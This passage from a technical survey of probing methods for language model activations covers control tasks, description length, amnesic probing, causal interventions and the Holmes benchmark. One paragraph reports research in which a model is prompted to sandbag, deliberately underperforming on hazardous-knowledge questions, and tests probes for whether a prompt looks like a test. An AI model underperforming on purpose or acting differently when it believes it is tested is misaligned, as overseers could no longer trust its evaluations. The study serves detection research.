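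Selectivity also depends on the representation. The linear part-of-speech probe was slightly less accurate on ELMo's second layer than on the first, but its selectivity was higher (31.4 versus 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, and that probes there use it as a shortcut. If so, the first layer's higher accuracy doesn't show that it represents parts of speech better.

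The representation can also contribute to success on a control task, contrary to the original idea that only the probe can, because random tags depend on word identity and activations contain it. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) raises this objection after a probe that prompts the language model scored 74.48% on random tags. That score would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, although another test in the paper had pointed to the opposite conclusion. A high control score may mean that the probe memorises well, or that the representation makes words easy to tell apart.

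A control task rules out only the shortcut it tests for, so high selectivity is weaker evidence that a representation encodes a property than Barez and colleagues suggest. A probe that predicts tags from some other correlate, such as a word's position in the sentence, could still have high selectivity, because it could do well on the real task and badly on random tags for words.

Researchers therefore need a control that matches the shortcut they suspect. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses such a control for probes on activations from a model's written reasoning. The probes predict whether patching an activation, or copying it into another run, recovers the answer. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well by using only an activation's position.

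One control in that study gives all activations at a position the same random label, to measure how well a probe can learn from position alone. Another shuffles the real labels within each position, to test whether the probe can separate successes from failures at the same point in the reasoning. Selectivity against the shuffled labels, measured by AUROC instead of accuracy, was positive for all 50 probes at the main layers and averaged 0.284 on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 on Qwen 2.5 7B. Position therefore cannot explain the whole result.

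### The argument for using the best probe

Hewitt and Liang's approach penalises a probe for being good at memorising. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argue that researchers should do the opposite and use the most accurate probe they can fit, however complex. With $R$ for the activation, $Z$ for the property and $X$ for the input, the argument runs:

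1. What a representation encodes about a property is their mutual information, $I(Z;R) = H(Z) - H(Z \mid R)$. Here $H(Z)$ is the uncertainty about the property in bits, and $H(Z \mid R)$ is the uncertainty that remains once the activation is known.
2. The network computes $R$ from $X$ alone, so, as explained earlier, $I(Z;R) \le I(Z;X)$.
3. A probe $q$ has an expected loss on new data, $H_q(Z \mid R)$, that is never below $H(Z \mid R)$. Therefore $I(Z;R) \ge H(Z) - H_q(Z \mid R)$.
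4. A lower loss brings this bound closer to the true value.

On one view, the probe with the lowest loss gives the best estimate of what the representation encodes. A probe can learn the task from an activation only if the activation contains the information, so on this view it makes no sense to ask whether the representation encodes the property or the probe has learned the task.

The third step holds because a probe's expected loss is the true remaining uncertainty plus a penalty for predicting the wrong probabilities, and that penalty is never negative. For English part-of-speech tags, Pimentel and colleagues estimated $H(Z)$ at 3.61 bits and got a loss of 0.23 bits from BERT's activations, so they could recover about 3.38 bits of information about the tags. With fastText, which gives each word the same vector in every context, the loss was 0.39 bits, so BERT's advantage was only 0.16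 bits.

They also reject the idea that memorising should count against a probe, because knowing a language involves memorising many words. Instead of a control task, they propose a control function, which changes the representation but not the labels. It replaces each contextual activation with a fixed vector for the same word, and the researcher measures how much information the replacement loses. The choice may matter little in practice, since Belinkov reports that later work found the two kinds of control almost equivalent, both in theory and in experiments.

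The two sides interpret the same errors differently. Hewitt and Liang noticed that the MLP often tagged "Systems" in names like "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural proper noun, more often than the linear probe did. They suspected that the MLP itself was combining separate signs that a word is plural and that it is part of a name into one category. Pimentel and colleagues reply that the more accurate probe makes fewer errors overall, so a weaker probe is more likely to mislead a researcher about what the model has learned.

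### Why the same information can be harder to use

The argument is mathematically sound, but its first premise defines "encodes" in a way that makes probing nearly useless for comparing representations. If no two words in context produce exactly the same activation, the sentence can in principle be recovered from the activations, and the inequality in the second step becomes an equality. BERT's activations then contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence does, and so do those of an untrained network that meets the same condition.

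Pimentel and colleagues themselves conclude that researchers would learn about language from a perfect probe, but nothing about the representation. Their estimates also show how far real probes are from perfect. In Basque, BERT appeared to contain 0.06 bits less information about part of speech than fastText, a result their theory rules out. The probe probably failed to find information that was there.

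The usual reply is that probing should measure how easily someone can extract a property. Alain and Bengio made this point by comparing a photograph of a lion with a printout of an image file. A network's later layers are also limited in how they can read an activation, so whether a property is in a form they can use depends on the network and not only on its input. Pimentel and colleagues accept that many researchers had ease of extraction in mind, and they call for a rigorous definition of it but don't offer one.

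The choice of probe should therefore depend on the question. A privacy audit should use the strongest probe available, whereas someone who claims that training has organised grammar in a simple way needs to account for how much the probe itself contributes to the score.

### Description length

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure that work in bits. Suppose Alice and Bob both have the activations, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. If they share a probe that gives the correct label probability $p$, sending that label takes $-\log_2 p$ bits. This is 1 bit when $p$ is 0.5 and about 0.07 bits when $p$ is 0.95. But they also need some way to share the probe, and a more complicated probe takes more bits to share.

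The online code gets round this by letting Bob fit the probe himself. Alice sends a first block of labels without any probe. They both then fit the same probe to those labels, using the same procedure and starting values, and use it to send the next block. They refit on everything sent so far and continue until Bob has all the labels. The total is

$$L = t_1 \log_2 K \;-\; \sum_{i=1}^{S-1}\ \sum_{j=t_i+1}^{t_{i+1}} \log_2 p_{\theta_i}(z_j \mid h_j),$$

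where $K$ is the number of possible labels, $S$ the number of blocks, $t_i$ the number of labels sent by the end of block $i$, and $\theta_i$ the probe fitted to the first $t_i$ labels.

The table shows an invented case with 100 labels of two kinds. For simplicity, each probe gives every correct label in a block the same probability.

| Labels sent | Labels used for fitting | Real task: probability | Real task: bits | Control task: probability | Control task: bits |
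|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 0 | 0.50 | 10.0 | 0.50 | 10.0 |
| 11–20 | 10 | 0.80 | 3.2 | 0.50 | 10.0 |
| 21–40 | 20 | 0.90 | 3.0 | 0.60 | 14.7 |
| 41–100 | 40 | 0.95 | 4.4 | 0.80 | 19.3 |
| Total | | | 20.7 | | 54.1 |

Without a probe, encoding the labels would take 100 bits. The probe compresses the real labels by a factor of 4.8 and the control labels by a factor of 1.8. After fitting on all 100 labels, both probes might have the same accuracy on new data. The code length would still be longer for the control task, because its probe needed many more examples to learn it.

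Voita and Titov repeated Hewitt and Liang's experiment with the larger MLP. On ELMo's first layer, accuracy was 97.5% for real tags and 91.9% for random ones, while the online code lengths were 96 and 515 kilobits. On the word vectors below that layer, the probe was less accurate on real tags (93.7%) than on random ones (96.3%), but the code was still shorter for the real tags, at 173 kilobits against 302. Of ten probe designs tested on these vectors, eight were more accurate on the random tags, but all ten gave shorter codes for the real ones.

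Code length also separates trained networks from untrained ones more clearly than accuracy does. On a larger part-of-speech dataset, probe accuracy was 97.8% on ELMo's first layer and 95.7% with random weights. The code length was 192 kilobits for the trained network and 294 for the random one.

Alice can also send the probe's weights directly, using what Voita and Titov call a variational code. Fitting the probe this way removes units that would take more bits to send than they save. An MLP that began with 1,000 units in each of two hidden layers kept 55 and 35 for the real tags, but 272 and 260 for the random ones. The two codes agreed on the main comparisons, so learning from few examples and needing only a small probe seem to reflect the same regularity.

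Code length still depends on the researcher's choices. The variational code requires a prior, an assumption made in advance about which weights are likely, and changing the prior can change which probe scores best. The online code depends on how the probe learns and on the size of the dataset, so code lengths from different datasets are hard to compare directly. Dividing the code length without a probe by the length with one gives a compression ratio, which the Holmes benchmark reports alongside selectivity.

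### Accuracy against complexity

Another option is to fit many probes and report how accuracy changes with complexity. In *Pareto Probing*, Pimentel and colleagues call a probe Pareto optimal if no other probe is both simpler and more accurate. The optimal probes form a frontier, and a representation is better if its frontier is higher.

Suppose three probes have complexities of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, with accuracies of 0.50, 0.80 and 0.75. The most complex probe is not on the Pareto frontier, because the middle one is both simpler and more accurate. The area under the frontier is $0.3(0.50) + 0.6(0.80) = 0.63$. Pimentel and colleagues call this area the Pareto hypervolume and recommend reporting it with the full curve, since the area alone doesn't show where the representations differ.

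The method needs a measure of the probe's complexity. For linear probes, Pimentel and colleagues used the rank of the weight matrix and a smoother substitute, the nuclear norm, which is the sum of the matrix's singular values. For MLPs, they shuffled the training labels and measured how many the probe could memorise. Unlike a control task, this shuffling can give the same word different labels in different places, and they scored the probe on its training data instead of held-out data.

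Their results show why simplicity can't be the only goal. On part-of-speech tags in Basque, Finnish and Turkish, fastText and vectors that identify only the word beat BERT at every level of probe complexity, as measured by the nuclear norm. A very simple probe can use little more than a word's identity, which those vectors provide directly. The researchers also adjusted the word-identity vectors during fitting while keeping the others fixed. This probably gave the word-identity vectors an additional advantage, because the norm counts only the probe's weights.

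Pimentel and colleagues blame the task more than the models and recommend harder tasks. When they trained probes to find every word's parent in the parse tree, BERT's hypervolume in English was 0.57, against 0.40 for fastText and 0.32 for the word-identity vectors. BERT also led in Basque, Finnish and Turkish, but in Marathi it scored 0.25 and fastText 0.27.

A researcher can combine this approach with control tasks. In *Does My Representation Capture X?*, Ferreira, Rozanova and colleagues (2021) recommend plotting both accuracy and selectivity against complexity. If selectivity starts to fall as accuracy rises, the probe has probably become flexible enough to fit the random labels. They trust a difference between two representations more if it holds across a range of complexities. They also advise comparing activations of the same length where possible, because shorter ones may reach their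 best score with a simpler probe and so look better than they are.

### A principled order of complexity

None of these methods explains why a rank, a norm or a count of hidden units should be the right scale. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* derives a scale, polynomial degree, from two requirements. A family of probes must stay the same when a network's coordinates change, as described earlier, and its scoring functions must form a finite-dimensional linear space, which limits what the probes can fit. The paper proves that the only families meeting both requirements are the polynomials up to some fixed degree, apart from the family that always outputs zero. Linear probes have degree 1, and quadratic probes, which also multiply pairs of numbers in the activation, have degree 2.

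When a linear probe fails, a researcher has reason to try a quadratic probe before an MLP. In one test, the label depended on whether two hidden features were equal. A linear probe was right 50% of the time and a quadratic probe 100%. The polynomial degree needed is also a finding about how the network encodes the property.

A quadratic probe can still be very large, with about 8.4 million coefficients for an activation of 4,096 numbers. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* therefore also tests a restricted version that multiplies two weighted sums. The probes had to decide whether a subject and verb agree in number, using 60 scores from simpler probes on Pythia-410m. The restricted probe had an AUROC of 0.955, compared with 0.872 for the full quadratic probe and 0.755 for a linear one. The full quadratic probe fitted its training data almost perfectly, so it had probably memorised some of it.

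The theorem is a limited guide to practice. The exact symmetry behind it holds only at the network's final layer, while researchers often probe the middle ones. The fitting can also depend on coordinates even if the family of probes doesn't. For example, L2 and nuclear norm penalties both penalise a probe less for reading a property that the network stores on a larger scale. A low degree also doesn't guarantee that a score comes from the representation. Even a linear probe learned 71% of Hewitt and Liang's random tags, and a quadratic probe has far more capacity to memorise.

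## Whether the model uses what the probe reads

A model may not use a property to produce its output, even when a probe for that property beats its baselines and the probe's accuracy comes from the representation rather than from the probe's own learning. A property is decodable if a probe of a stated kind predicts it from new activations better than a fair baseline does. A model causally uses a property at a layer if changing only that property in the activation changes the output. A property is incidentally encoded if it is decodable but not needed for the model's training task.

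Whether a property counts as decodable depends on the kind of probe. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) removed coarse part-of-speech tags from one of BERT's first seven layers until linear probes could no longer find them there. Probes on later layers lost only about 6 to 13 points of accuracy, so the information must have survived in a form that a linear probe couldn't read.

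Whether a model uses the information a probe reads can vary from one input to the next. *Can LSTM Learn to Capture Agreement?* (2018) examines a recurrent network that recovers the suffixes of Basque words. Even when the network chose a wrong suffix, its activations largely contained the information needed for the right one. The network may have used that information for other words but not for these.

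When a layer encodes a property without using it, it is hard to tell whether the model never uses the property or used it in an earlier layer. Removing information about phrase boundaries from BERT's last layer did little or no harm to its word predictions, but removing it from the middle layers did some. BERT may use phrase boundaries in its middle layers and still encode them in the last layer, where it has little or no use for them. A claim that a model "doesn't use" a property should therefore name the layer.

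### Training a model that has no need for the property

One argument that a model uses the information a probe can decode is that training doesn't reward keeping information the task doesn't need. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) tested this argument in *Probing the Probing Paradigm* using control datasets. Unlike a control task, which randomises the probe's labels, a control dataset changes the data the probed model learns from.

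Ravichander and colleagues used models that read two sentences and decide whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. They kept only the 69,652 training pairs in which both main verbs are in the past tense, so that tense couldn't help to distinguish the three answers. They trained sentence encoders on these pairs and, for comparison, others on an equally large sample of ordinary pairs. They then froze the encoders and fitted a small MLP to predict tense from the encodings of sentences in both tenses. They did the same for the grammatical number of the subject and of the object.

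The table gives the probe's accuracy for an encoder that averages the states of a recurrent network. Guessing would score 50%.

| Property | Encoder trained on ordinary pairs | Encoder trained on pairs where the property never varies |
|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.9% | 82.8% |
| Number of the subject | 79.5% | 78.8% |
| Number of the object | 76.1% | 75.5% |

Three other encoders gave similar results, and the largest gap anywhere was 2.6 points. The probe can't have succeeded by memorising particular verbs and nouns, because the words that carried each property in its training data didn't carry it in the test data.

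Most of the information came from the word vectors. The encoders started from GloVe vectors, which other researchers had trained on a separate task. When Ravichander and colleagues trained on all the ordinary pairs but started from random vectors, accuracy on tense fell from 82.5% to 61.4%. Encoders trained on the ordinary and control datasets scored about the same with random vectors, as they had with GloVe.

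They also built an artificial task in which a network decides whether two strings start with the same letter. They inserted the letter "c" into a random half of the strings, where it had no bearing on the answer. A probe could still detect "c" with accuracy well above chance. Smaller networks did the task equally well but kept less information about "c", so a large network may retain useless information because it has spare capacity.

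Some variation in tense probably remained in the control datasets, because Ravichander and colleagues assigned tense automatically and their labels matched those of the original probing dataset only 89% of the time. The experiment still undermines the argument from training, because the probe's score barely depended on whether tense could help with the training task. But it doesn't establish that the encoders trained on ordinary pairs used tense.

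### Removing the property

Amnesic probing tests for use more directly, by removing the property and measuring how much worse the model gets at its own task. The researcher fits a linear probe with weights $w$ and subtracts from each activation its component along $w$:

$$h' = h - \frac{w^\top h}{\lVert w\rVert^2}\,w.$$

For example, if $w = (1,1)$ and $h = (3,1)$, then $h' = (1,-1)$ and $w^\top h' = 0$. Every activation now gets the same score, so this probe can no longer tell them apart. A new probe might find the property along another direction, so the researcher fits one to the changed activations, removes its direction too, and repeats. This is called iterative nullspace projection (INLP). Elazar and colleagues stopped when the latest probe's accuracy was within one point of that from always guessing the most common label.

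They applied it to BERT's last layer and measured how often BERT still predicted the right word. The input included that word in this version of the test, so BERT's accuracy started at 94%. Any large change to an activation might lower accuracy, so they also removed the same number of random directions as a control.

| Property removed | Probe's accuracy before removal | Directions removed | BERT's accuracy afterwards | BERT's accuracy after random removal |
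|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Fine part of speech | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Coarse part of speech | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entity | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

A probe could find the start of a phrase with 85% accuracy, compared with 59% for always guessing the most common label, yet removing this information made BERT very slightly better. Across the six properties, the probe's accuracy had almost no correlation with how much removing the property hurt BERT, though six is a small sample for a correlation.

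The table's best evidence of use is for part of speech, since removing it did far more damage than removing random directions. Elazar and colleagues also count dependency labels (a word's grammatical role, such as subject) as important, but the evidence is weak because removing them meant removing 738 directions from activations of 768 numbers, which leaves little information of any kind. When the researchers hid the word from BERT, its accuracy was 4.7% whether they removed those directions or random ones.

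Another control tests whether INLP removed more than the target property. Elazar and colleagues gave the model the correct labels for the removed property and retrained its output layer. Accuracy returned close to or above its original level for every property except dependency labels, where it reached only 74%. In that case, INLP had evidently removed other information too.

The average over all words also hides large differences between parts of speech. With the word hidden, removing coarse part-of-speech information cut BERT's accuracy from 82% to 17% on determiners, such as "the", but only from 43% to 34% on nouns. Many predictions changed from function words to content words. In one sentence, for example, "and" became "rotate".

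### Pushing the activation along the probe's gradient

A researcher can also use a probe to strengthen a model's representation of a property. In *Under the Hood*, Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018) did this with grammatical number in an LSTM, a type of recurrent network, trained as a language model. The LSTM had to give the right verb form a higher probability than the wrong one in sentences where several words, often including other nouns, separate the subject from the verb. Probes had shown that in sentences the LSTM got wrong, the information about number was often already corrupted at the subject.

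Giulianelli and colleagues therefore stopped the LSTM just after the subject and asked a probe for the number of the verb. They moved the activations a small step in the direction that reduced the probe's error $L$, then let the LSTM continue:

$$h' = h - \eta\,\nabla_h L.$$

For a logistic regression probe, this step adds $\eta(y-p)w$ to the activation, where $\eta$ is the step size, $y$ is the correct label, and $p$ is the probe's probability. With the paper's step size of 0.5, if the probe rates a plural subject 30% likely to be plural, the step adds $0.35w$ to its activation.

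The LSTM's accuracy rose from 78.1% to 85.4% on the 41 original sentences, a gain of only three correct answers. On 369 nonsense versions with the same grammar, it rose from 70.7% to 75.6%, a gain of 18. The probabilities of other words hardly changed, which suggests that the push didn't disrupt the LSTM generally.

Giulianelli and colleagues conclude that probes can pick up features the model uses, while Elazar and colleagues conclude that a high probe score doesn't show that the model uses the property. These conclusions are compatible, because a model can use some decodable properties and not others, though Belinkov presents them as contrary.

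The experiments also differ in ways that made each result more likely. Giulianelli and colleagues chose a property the task requires, and intervened while the LSTM still had most of the sentence to process. Elazar and colleagues tested six properties at a layer after which BERT only had to predict the word.

Pushing and removing also test different things. A successful push shows that the rest of the network responds to the direction, but that direction may normally play no part in the network's answer. Here the push also supplied the correct label, which the LSTM may not have computed on its own. If removal harms performance, the network depended on something in the removed directions. If it does no harm, the network may not have used the property, or it may have reached the same answer another way.

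### Checking the intervention itself

All these experiments rely on the intervention to change the intended property and leave everything else alone. In *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) measure how well interventions do both. Completeness is how fully an intervention changes its target property, and selectivity is how well it leaves other properties unchanged. This differs from Hewitt and Liang's selectivity, which compares real and random labels.

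To measure them, Canby and colleagues fit separate validation probes on data that played no part in building the intervention. If $P$ is a validation probe's probabilities for the target property and $Q$ those for another property, then

$$C = 1-\delta(P_{\text{after}},P_{\text{goal}}), \qquad S = 1-\frac{\delta(Q_{\text{after}},Q_{\text{before}})}{m}, \qquad R = \frac{2CS}{C+S}.$$

The distance $\delta$ is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities, and $m$ is the largest possible shift. $R$ is the overall reliability. When erasing a property, the goal is equal probabilities for all its values, and the completeness formula rescales scores so that they still run from 0 to 1.

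Suppose an intervention is meant to make a singular subject plural. Afterwards, a validation probe gives "plural" a probability of 0.9, so completeness is 0.9. The probability that another noun is plural also falls from 0.8 to 0.6. The largest possible shift was 0.8, so selectivity is $1 - 0.2/0.8 = 0.75$, and reliability is 0.82.

Canby and colleagues tested six methods on BERT with sentences such as "the boy with the keys [MASK] the door", where BERT has to choose between "locks" and "lock". The target was the grammatical number of the subject ("boy"), and the methods were supposed to leave the number of the noun before the verb ("keys") unchanged. The table gives the last-layer results for each method at that method's most reliable setting.

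| Method | How it changes the activation | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | moves it to the other side of linear probes' boundaries | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | follows an MLP probe's gradient | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| AutoAttack | follows an MLP probe's gradient | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| PGD | follows an MLP probe's gradient | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| INLP | removes linear probes' directions | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
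| RLACE | removes a small linear subspace | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

The three gradient methods were the most reliable in layers 1 to 9, and AlterRep was the most reliable in the last three. Every method became less selective when made strong enough. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) concludes that, after a powerful intervention, a change in behaviour may come from collateral damage rather than from changing the target property.

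Amnesic probing relies on INLP, which had a completeness of 0.33. If INLP leaves much of a property behind, a model whose behavior doesn't change may still be using what remains. But the score may be low partly because of how completeness is measured. No English sentence has a subject with its number erased, so after INLP the validation probe reads activations unlike any it was fitted on. AlterRep, which changes the number instead of erasing it, used the same linear probes as INLP and scored 1.00, perhaps because activations for plural subjects do exist. Canby and colleagues think this problem affects erasure methods in general.

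*Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison on Llama-3-8B. The probes were more than 90% accurate, but interventions built from them were much less reliable on agreement in Wikipedia sentences. Reliability was 0.77 for AlterRep, 0.47 for PGD and 0.42 for FGSM.

Their own method uses no probe and had a reliability of 0.87. It follows the gradient of the difference between the model's scores for the two verb forms. They applied it at the last layer, where following this gradient raises the score for "are" relative to "is" by construction, whether or not the model had used the subject's number to choose between them. The method controls the output well, but its success is weak evidence about how the model normally chooses the verb form.

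### Probe scores compared with behaviour

A probe can also score well but have almost no effect on behaviour. In *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) fitted difference-of-means probes to tell test prompts from real use in Llama-3.3-70B. The probe they chose had an AUROC of 0.816, against 0.598 for the better of two simple baselines, which counted special characters.

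They then tested whether steering along the probes' directions could stop the model from sandbagging (deliberately underperforming). On 1,000 questions about hazardous knowledge, the model normally got 58.6% right, but only 15.6% when its prompt told it to sandbag. Steering recovered less than 5% of this 43-point gap, while adding a sentence about deployment to the prompt recovered 83% of it.

This doesn't show that the model ignores whether it is being tested. It was underperforming because of an instruction, which it could follow without considering whether it was being tested. Nguyen and colleagues also didn't measure completeness, so the steering may not have changed the property much. Steering with SAE latents recovered more, up to 25%, but a latent for Japanese emoticons recovered about 22%, so we can't infer much about evaluation awareness from an effect of that size.

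Probes can still help decide where to intervene. In *PRISM*, Bonás, Almeida and colleagues (2026) fitted a logistic regression at every layer to predict whether a model was about to propose a harmful tool call. They picked the layer where it predicted best, then estimated a separate direction from how activations varied with the rate of harmful calls. In Llama-3.1-8B, intervening along one such direction cut harmful calls in Arabic by 22 percentage points, although they had used no Arabic for fitting or tuning. Showing that the probe found the right layer would also require intervening at layers where it predicted poorly.

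### What each claim requires

*What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) adds a useful condition for saying that a network has learned a property. No function as simple as the probe should be able to read the property directly from the network's input. Otherwise the network may only have passed it along. The table includes the claim that a network has learned a property because it requires more than decodability but doesn't require that the network use the property.

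| Claim | Evidence it needs | What is not enough |
|---|---|---|
| The property is decodable at this layer | A probe of a stated kind beats a fair baseline on held-out data | A high score with no baseline |
| It is easy to extract | The score holds up with a simple probe or few examples, or the labels have a short code length, as Voita and Titov measure it | High accuracy from a large MLP |
| The network learned it | The same kind of probe fails on the network's input | Decodability from the activations alone |
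| The model uses it at this layer | A complete and selective intervention changes the output in the expected way, and random changes of the same size don't | Any probe score, or a steering effect without controls |
| The model doesn't need it at this layer | Complete removal leaves the output unchanged | An intervention of unknown completeness that has no effect |

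## Scoring by type of property instead of by task

The tests described so far mostly concern one property in one model. Researchers often want to make broader claims, for example that one model's activations hold more grammatical information than another's, or that one family of probes is better than another. A score on a single task is weak evidence for either claim, because a different task might produce a different ranking.

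Categorical evaluation groups scores under stated categories and draws conclusions for each category instead of each task. The phrase has no fixed meaning in the literature. Researchers who work this way usually say they report results by type, phenomenon or category.

Researchers group scores by type of property either to rank models or to rank probe families. To rank models, they use the same kind of probe throughout and change only the model, so that differences in score can be attributed to the models. To rank probe families, they keep the model fixed and change the probe, as Kantamneni and colleagues did on their 113 datasets. Most work that groups tasks by type of property has ranked models.

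### Ten tasks in three groups

*What you can cram into a single \$&!#\* vector* (Conneau et al., 2018) sorts ten probing tasks into three groups. The two surface tasks, predicting the length of a sentence and identifying which of 1,000 words it contains, require no knowledge of the language. The three syntactic tasks concern the order of words, the depth of the parse tree and the phrases at the top of the tree. The five semantic tasks are to predict the tense of the main verb and the grammatical number of its subject and of its object, and to detect replaced words and swapped clauses.

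The probed models were sentence encoders, which turn a whole sentence into one vector. Each task had 100,000 training sentences, and the probe was an MLP. As in the experiments of Ravichander and colleagues, the tense and number tasks used different target words for training and testing.

The table averages the published accuracies by group for four versions of one recurrent encoder. They differ only in their training.

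| Encoder's training | Surface | Syntactic | Semantic | All ten tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduce the input sentence | 58.3% | 64.1% | 80.4% | 71.1% |
| Judge whether one sentence follows from another | 79.5% | 59.1% | 75.3% | 71.3% |
| Translate English into French | 69.2% | 69.1% | 83.5% | 76.3% |
| None | 81.1% | 62.9% | 79.7% | 74.9% |

The first two encoders have about the same average score across all ten tasks, but the second is 21 points better on surface tasks and about 5 points worse on syntactic and semantic tasks. The untrained encoder beats both overall. It is 23 points ahead of the first on surface tasks and slightly behind on the rest, while most of its lead over the second comes from syntactic and semantic tasks. All four encoders start from pretrained word vectors, which helps explain how one with no further training can do so well.

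### The design of Holmes

By 2023, few results from probing language models were comparable. The 274 studies that Waldis and colleagues reviewed covered 289 tasks and 161 models, but even part-of-speech tagging, the most common task, had been tried on only 23% of the models. Their benchmark, Holmes, tests every model on the same 208 English datasets, which cover 66 linguistic phenomena grouped into five types.

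| Type | Datasets | What it covers | Example of a task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morphology | 19 | the structure of words | Is "the cucumber were hurled" correct? |
| Syntax | 75 | the structure of sentences | What part of speech is "cucumber"? |
| Semantics | 67 | the meaning of words | Does "into the air" express a direction? |
| Reasoning | 19 | logical deduction, negation and speculation | Does the sentence contain a negation? |
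| Discourse | 28 | relations across a text | Is this passage central or supporting? |

Waldis and colleagues call morphology and syntax formal types, because they concern the rules of the language, and the other three functional.

For each dataset, they run the frozen model on the texts and take activations from its last layer. Depending on the task, they use the activation of a single word or the average over a phrase or sentence. They then fit a linear probe and score it on held-out examples, using macro F1 for classes and a correlation coefficient for numbers. They repeat this five times with different random seeds. Every probe uses the same learning rate, batch size and number of passes through the data. This keeps the procedure uniform, but the settings may suit some models' activations better than others.

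Waldis and colleagues tested 59 models, from simple word vectors to versions of Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters. Encoding the texts with a model of that size takes about six days on one graphics processor, and fitting the probes takes another two. A reduced version of the benchmark, FlashHolmes, uses one thirty-second of the training examples and about 3% of the computation. Switching to it should change a model's rank by no more than about 1.5 places.

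### The mean winning rate

A macro F1 of 0.7 and a correlation of 0.7 aren't the same achievement, so averaging them makes little sense. Holmes therefore ranks models by their mean winning rate, a measure taken from an earlier benchmark called HELM. It is the share of comparisons with other models that a model wins. For $m$ models and a set of tasks $T$, it can be written as

$$\mathrm{MWR}(l) = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t \in T}\frac{1}{m-1}\sum_{l' \neq l}\mathbf{1}\big[s_t(l) > s_t(l')\big],$$

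where $s_t(l)$ is the score of model $l$ on task $t$, and the bracket counts 1 for a win and 0 otherwise.

This makes different metrics comparable, but it discards the size of each win. It also makes a model's result depend on which other models are in the comparison. Suppose model A beats model B on three of five tasks, so A's winning rate is 60% and B's is 40%. Then model C joins the comparison, coming last on the three tasks A won and between B and A on the other two. A still wins all its comparisons on three tasks and none on two, so it stays at 60%. B now wins half its comparisons on three tasks and all of them on two, so it rises to 70% and overtakes A, although neither model's scores have changed.

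This matters for Holmes because 16 of its 59 models belong to Pythia, a family that EleutherAI trained for research. A model's winning rate therefore depends quite heavily on how it compares with the Pythia models.

### What the five types reveal

Grouping properties by type is useful only if the types rank the models differently. Waldis and colleagues checked this with Kendall's rank correlation, which is 100 when two rankings agree on every pair of models and 0 when they agree on half of the pairs. The correlation between types averaged 54.7, so, ignoring ties, two types ranked about 77% of pairs in the same order on average. Discourse differed most from the other types, with an average correlation of 44.4.

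Each type's correlation with the overall ranking was higher, at 68.4 on average. Some of that agreement is automatic, because each type contributes to the overall result.

Scoring by type also shows the effects of instruction tuning, the additional training that teaches a model to follow requests, in more detail. Waldis and colleagues compared tuned models with the versions they were built from. The table gives the average change in winning rate they report, and the lowest and highest changes among the eleven comparisons they list.

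| Type | Average change | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morphology | +10% | −8% | +41% |
| Syntax | +5% | −4% | +15% |
| Semantics | −3% | −13% | +6% |
| Reasoning | +4% | −8% | +11% |
| Discourse | −1% | −13% | +13% |
| Overall | +2% | −4% | +12% |

The effect of tuning varies by type of property, although the overall figure is only +2%. Morphology had a fairly consistent gain, with nine of the eleven tuned models improving. Semantics had a smaller loss, with six models getting worse and three improving. The discourse figure of −1% is best read as no effect. The eleven listed comparisons average slightly above zero, so the reported figure may include models that the list omits.

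Waldis and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning makes models better at mimicking language than at understanding it. Their result for reasoning doesn't fit this well, because they class reasoning as functional, yet it improved almost as much as syntax. The variation between models is also large compared with the averages. On morphology, tuning improved Vicuna, a 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, by 26% but left Orca-2, another version of the same size, unchanged. The choice of tuning data and method therefore probably matters as much as whether a model is tuned.

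Model architecture had a larger effect than tuning. Among models with up to 220 million parameters, encoders such as BERT had an average winning rate of 52%, compared with 21% for decoders such as GPT-2. The gap was widest in morphology and syntax. An encoder's activation for a word can draw on the words on both sides, while a decoder's can draw only on those before it. This puts decoders at a disadvantage on tasks such as part-of-speech tagging, where the next word often helps.

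Comparing average scores between types is riskier than comparing models within a type. Waldis and colleagues report that models encode formal phenomena strongly and functional ones less well. But all 19 morphology datasets use yes-or-no labels, so guessing gets a macro F1 of about 0.5, whereas many other datasets have a long list of possible labels. The difference in scores may be partly due to task format.

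### How reliable the scores are

The standard deviation of scores across the five random seeds averaged 0.02, so random variation in fitting the probes is unlikely to explain large differences between models, although it could affect close rankings. In the other checks, described earlier, the probes compressed the labels by a factor of 1.9 on average and had a mean selectivity of 0.31. Datasets with higher scores also tended to have higher compression and selectivity.

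To save computation, Waldis and colleagues tested selectivity only on models with 10 to 200 million parameters. Larger models usually have longer activations, so a linear probe trained on them has more weights and can memorise more. The check therefore leaves out the models for which memorisation is the greatest concern.

A more serious limitation is that Holmes reads only the last layer. *The Grammar of Transformers* looked at 56 studies that report where probes for syntax do best, and the middle layers were the most common result. In a decoder, the last layer has to prepare the prediction of the next word, so some of the gap between encoders and decoders may come from the choice of layer. Waldis and colleagues acknowledge that the last layer gives only a partial picture.

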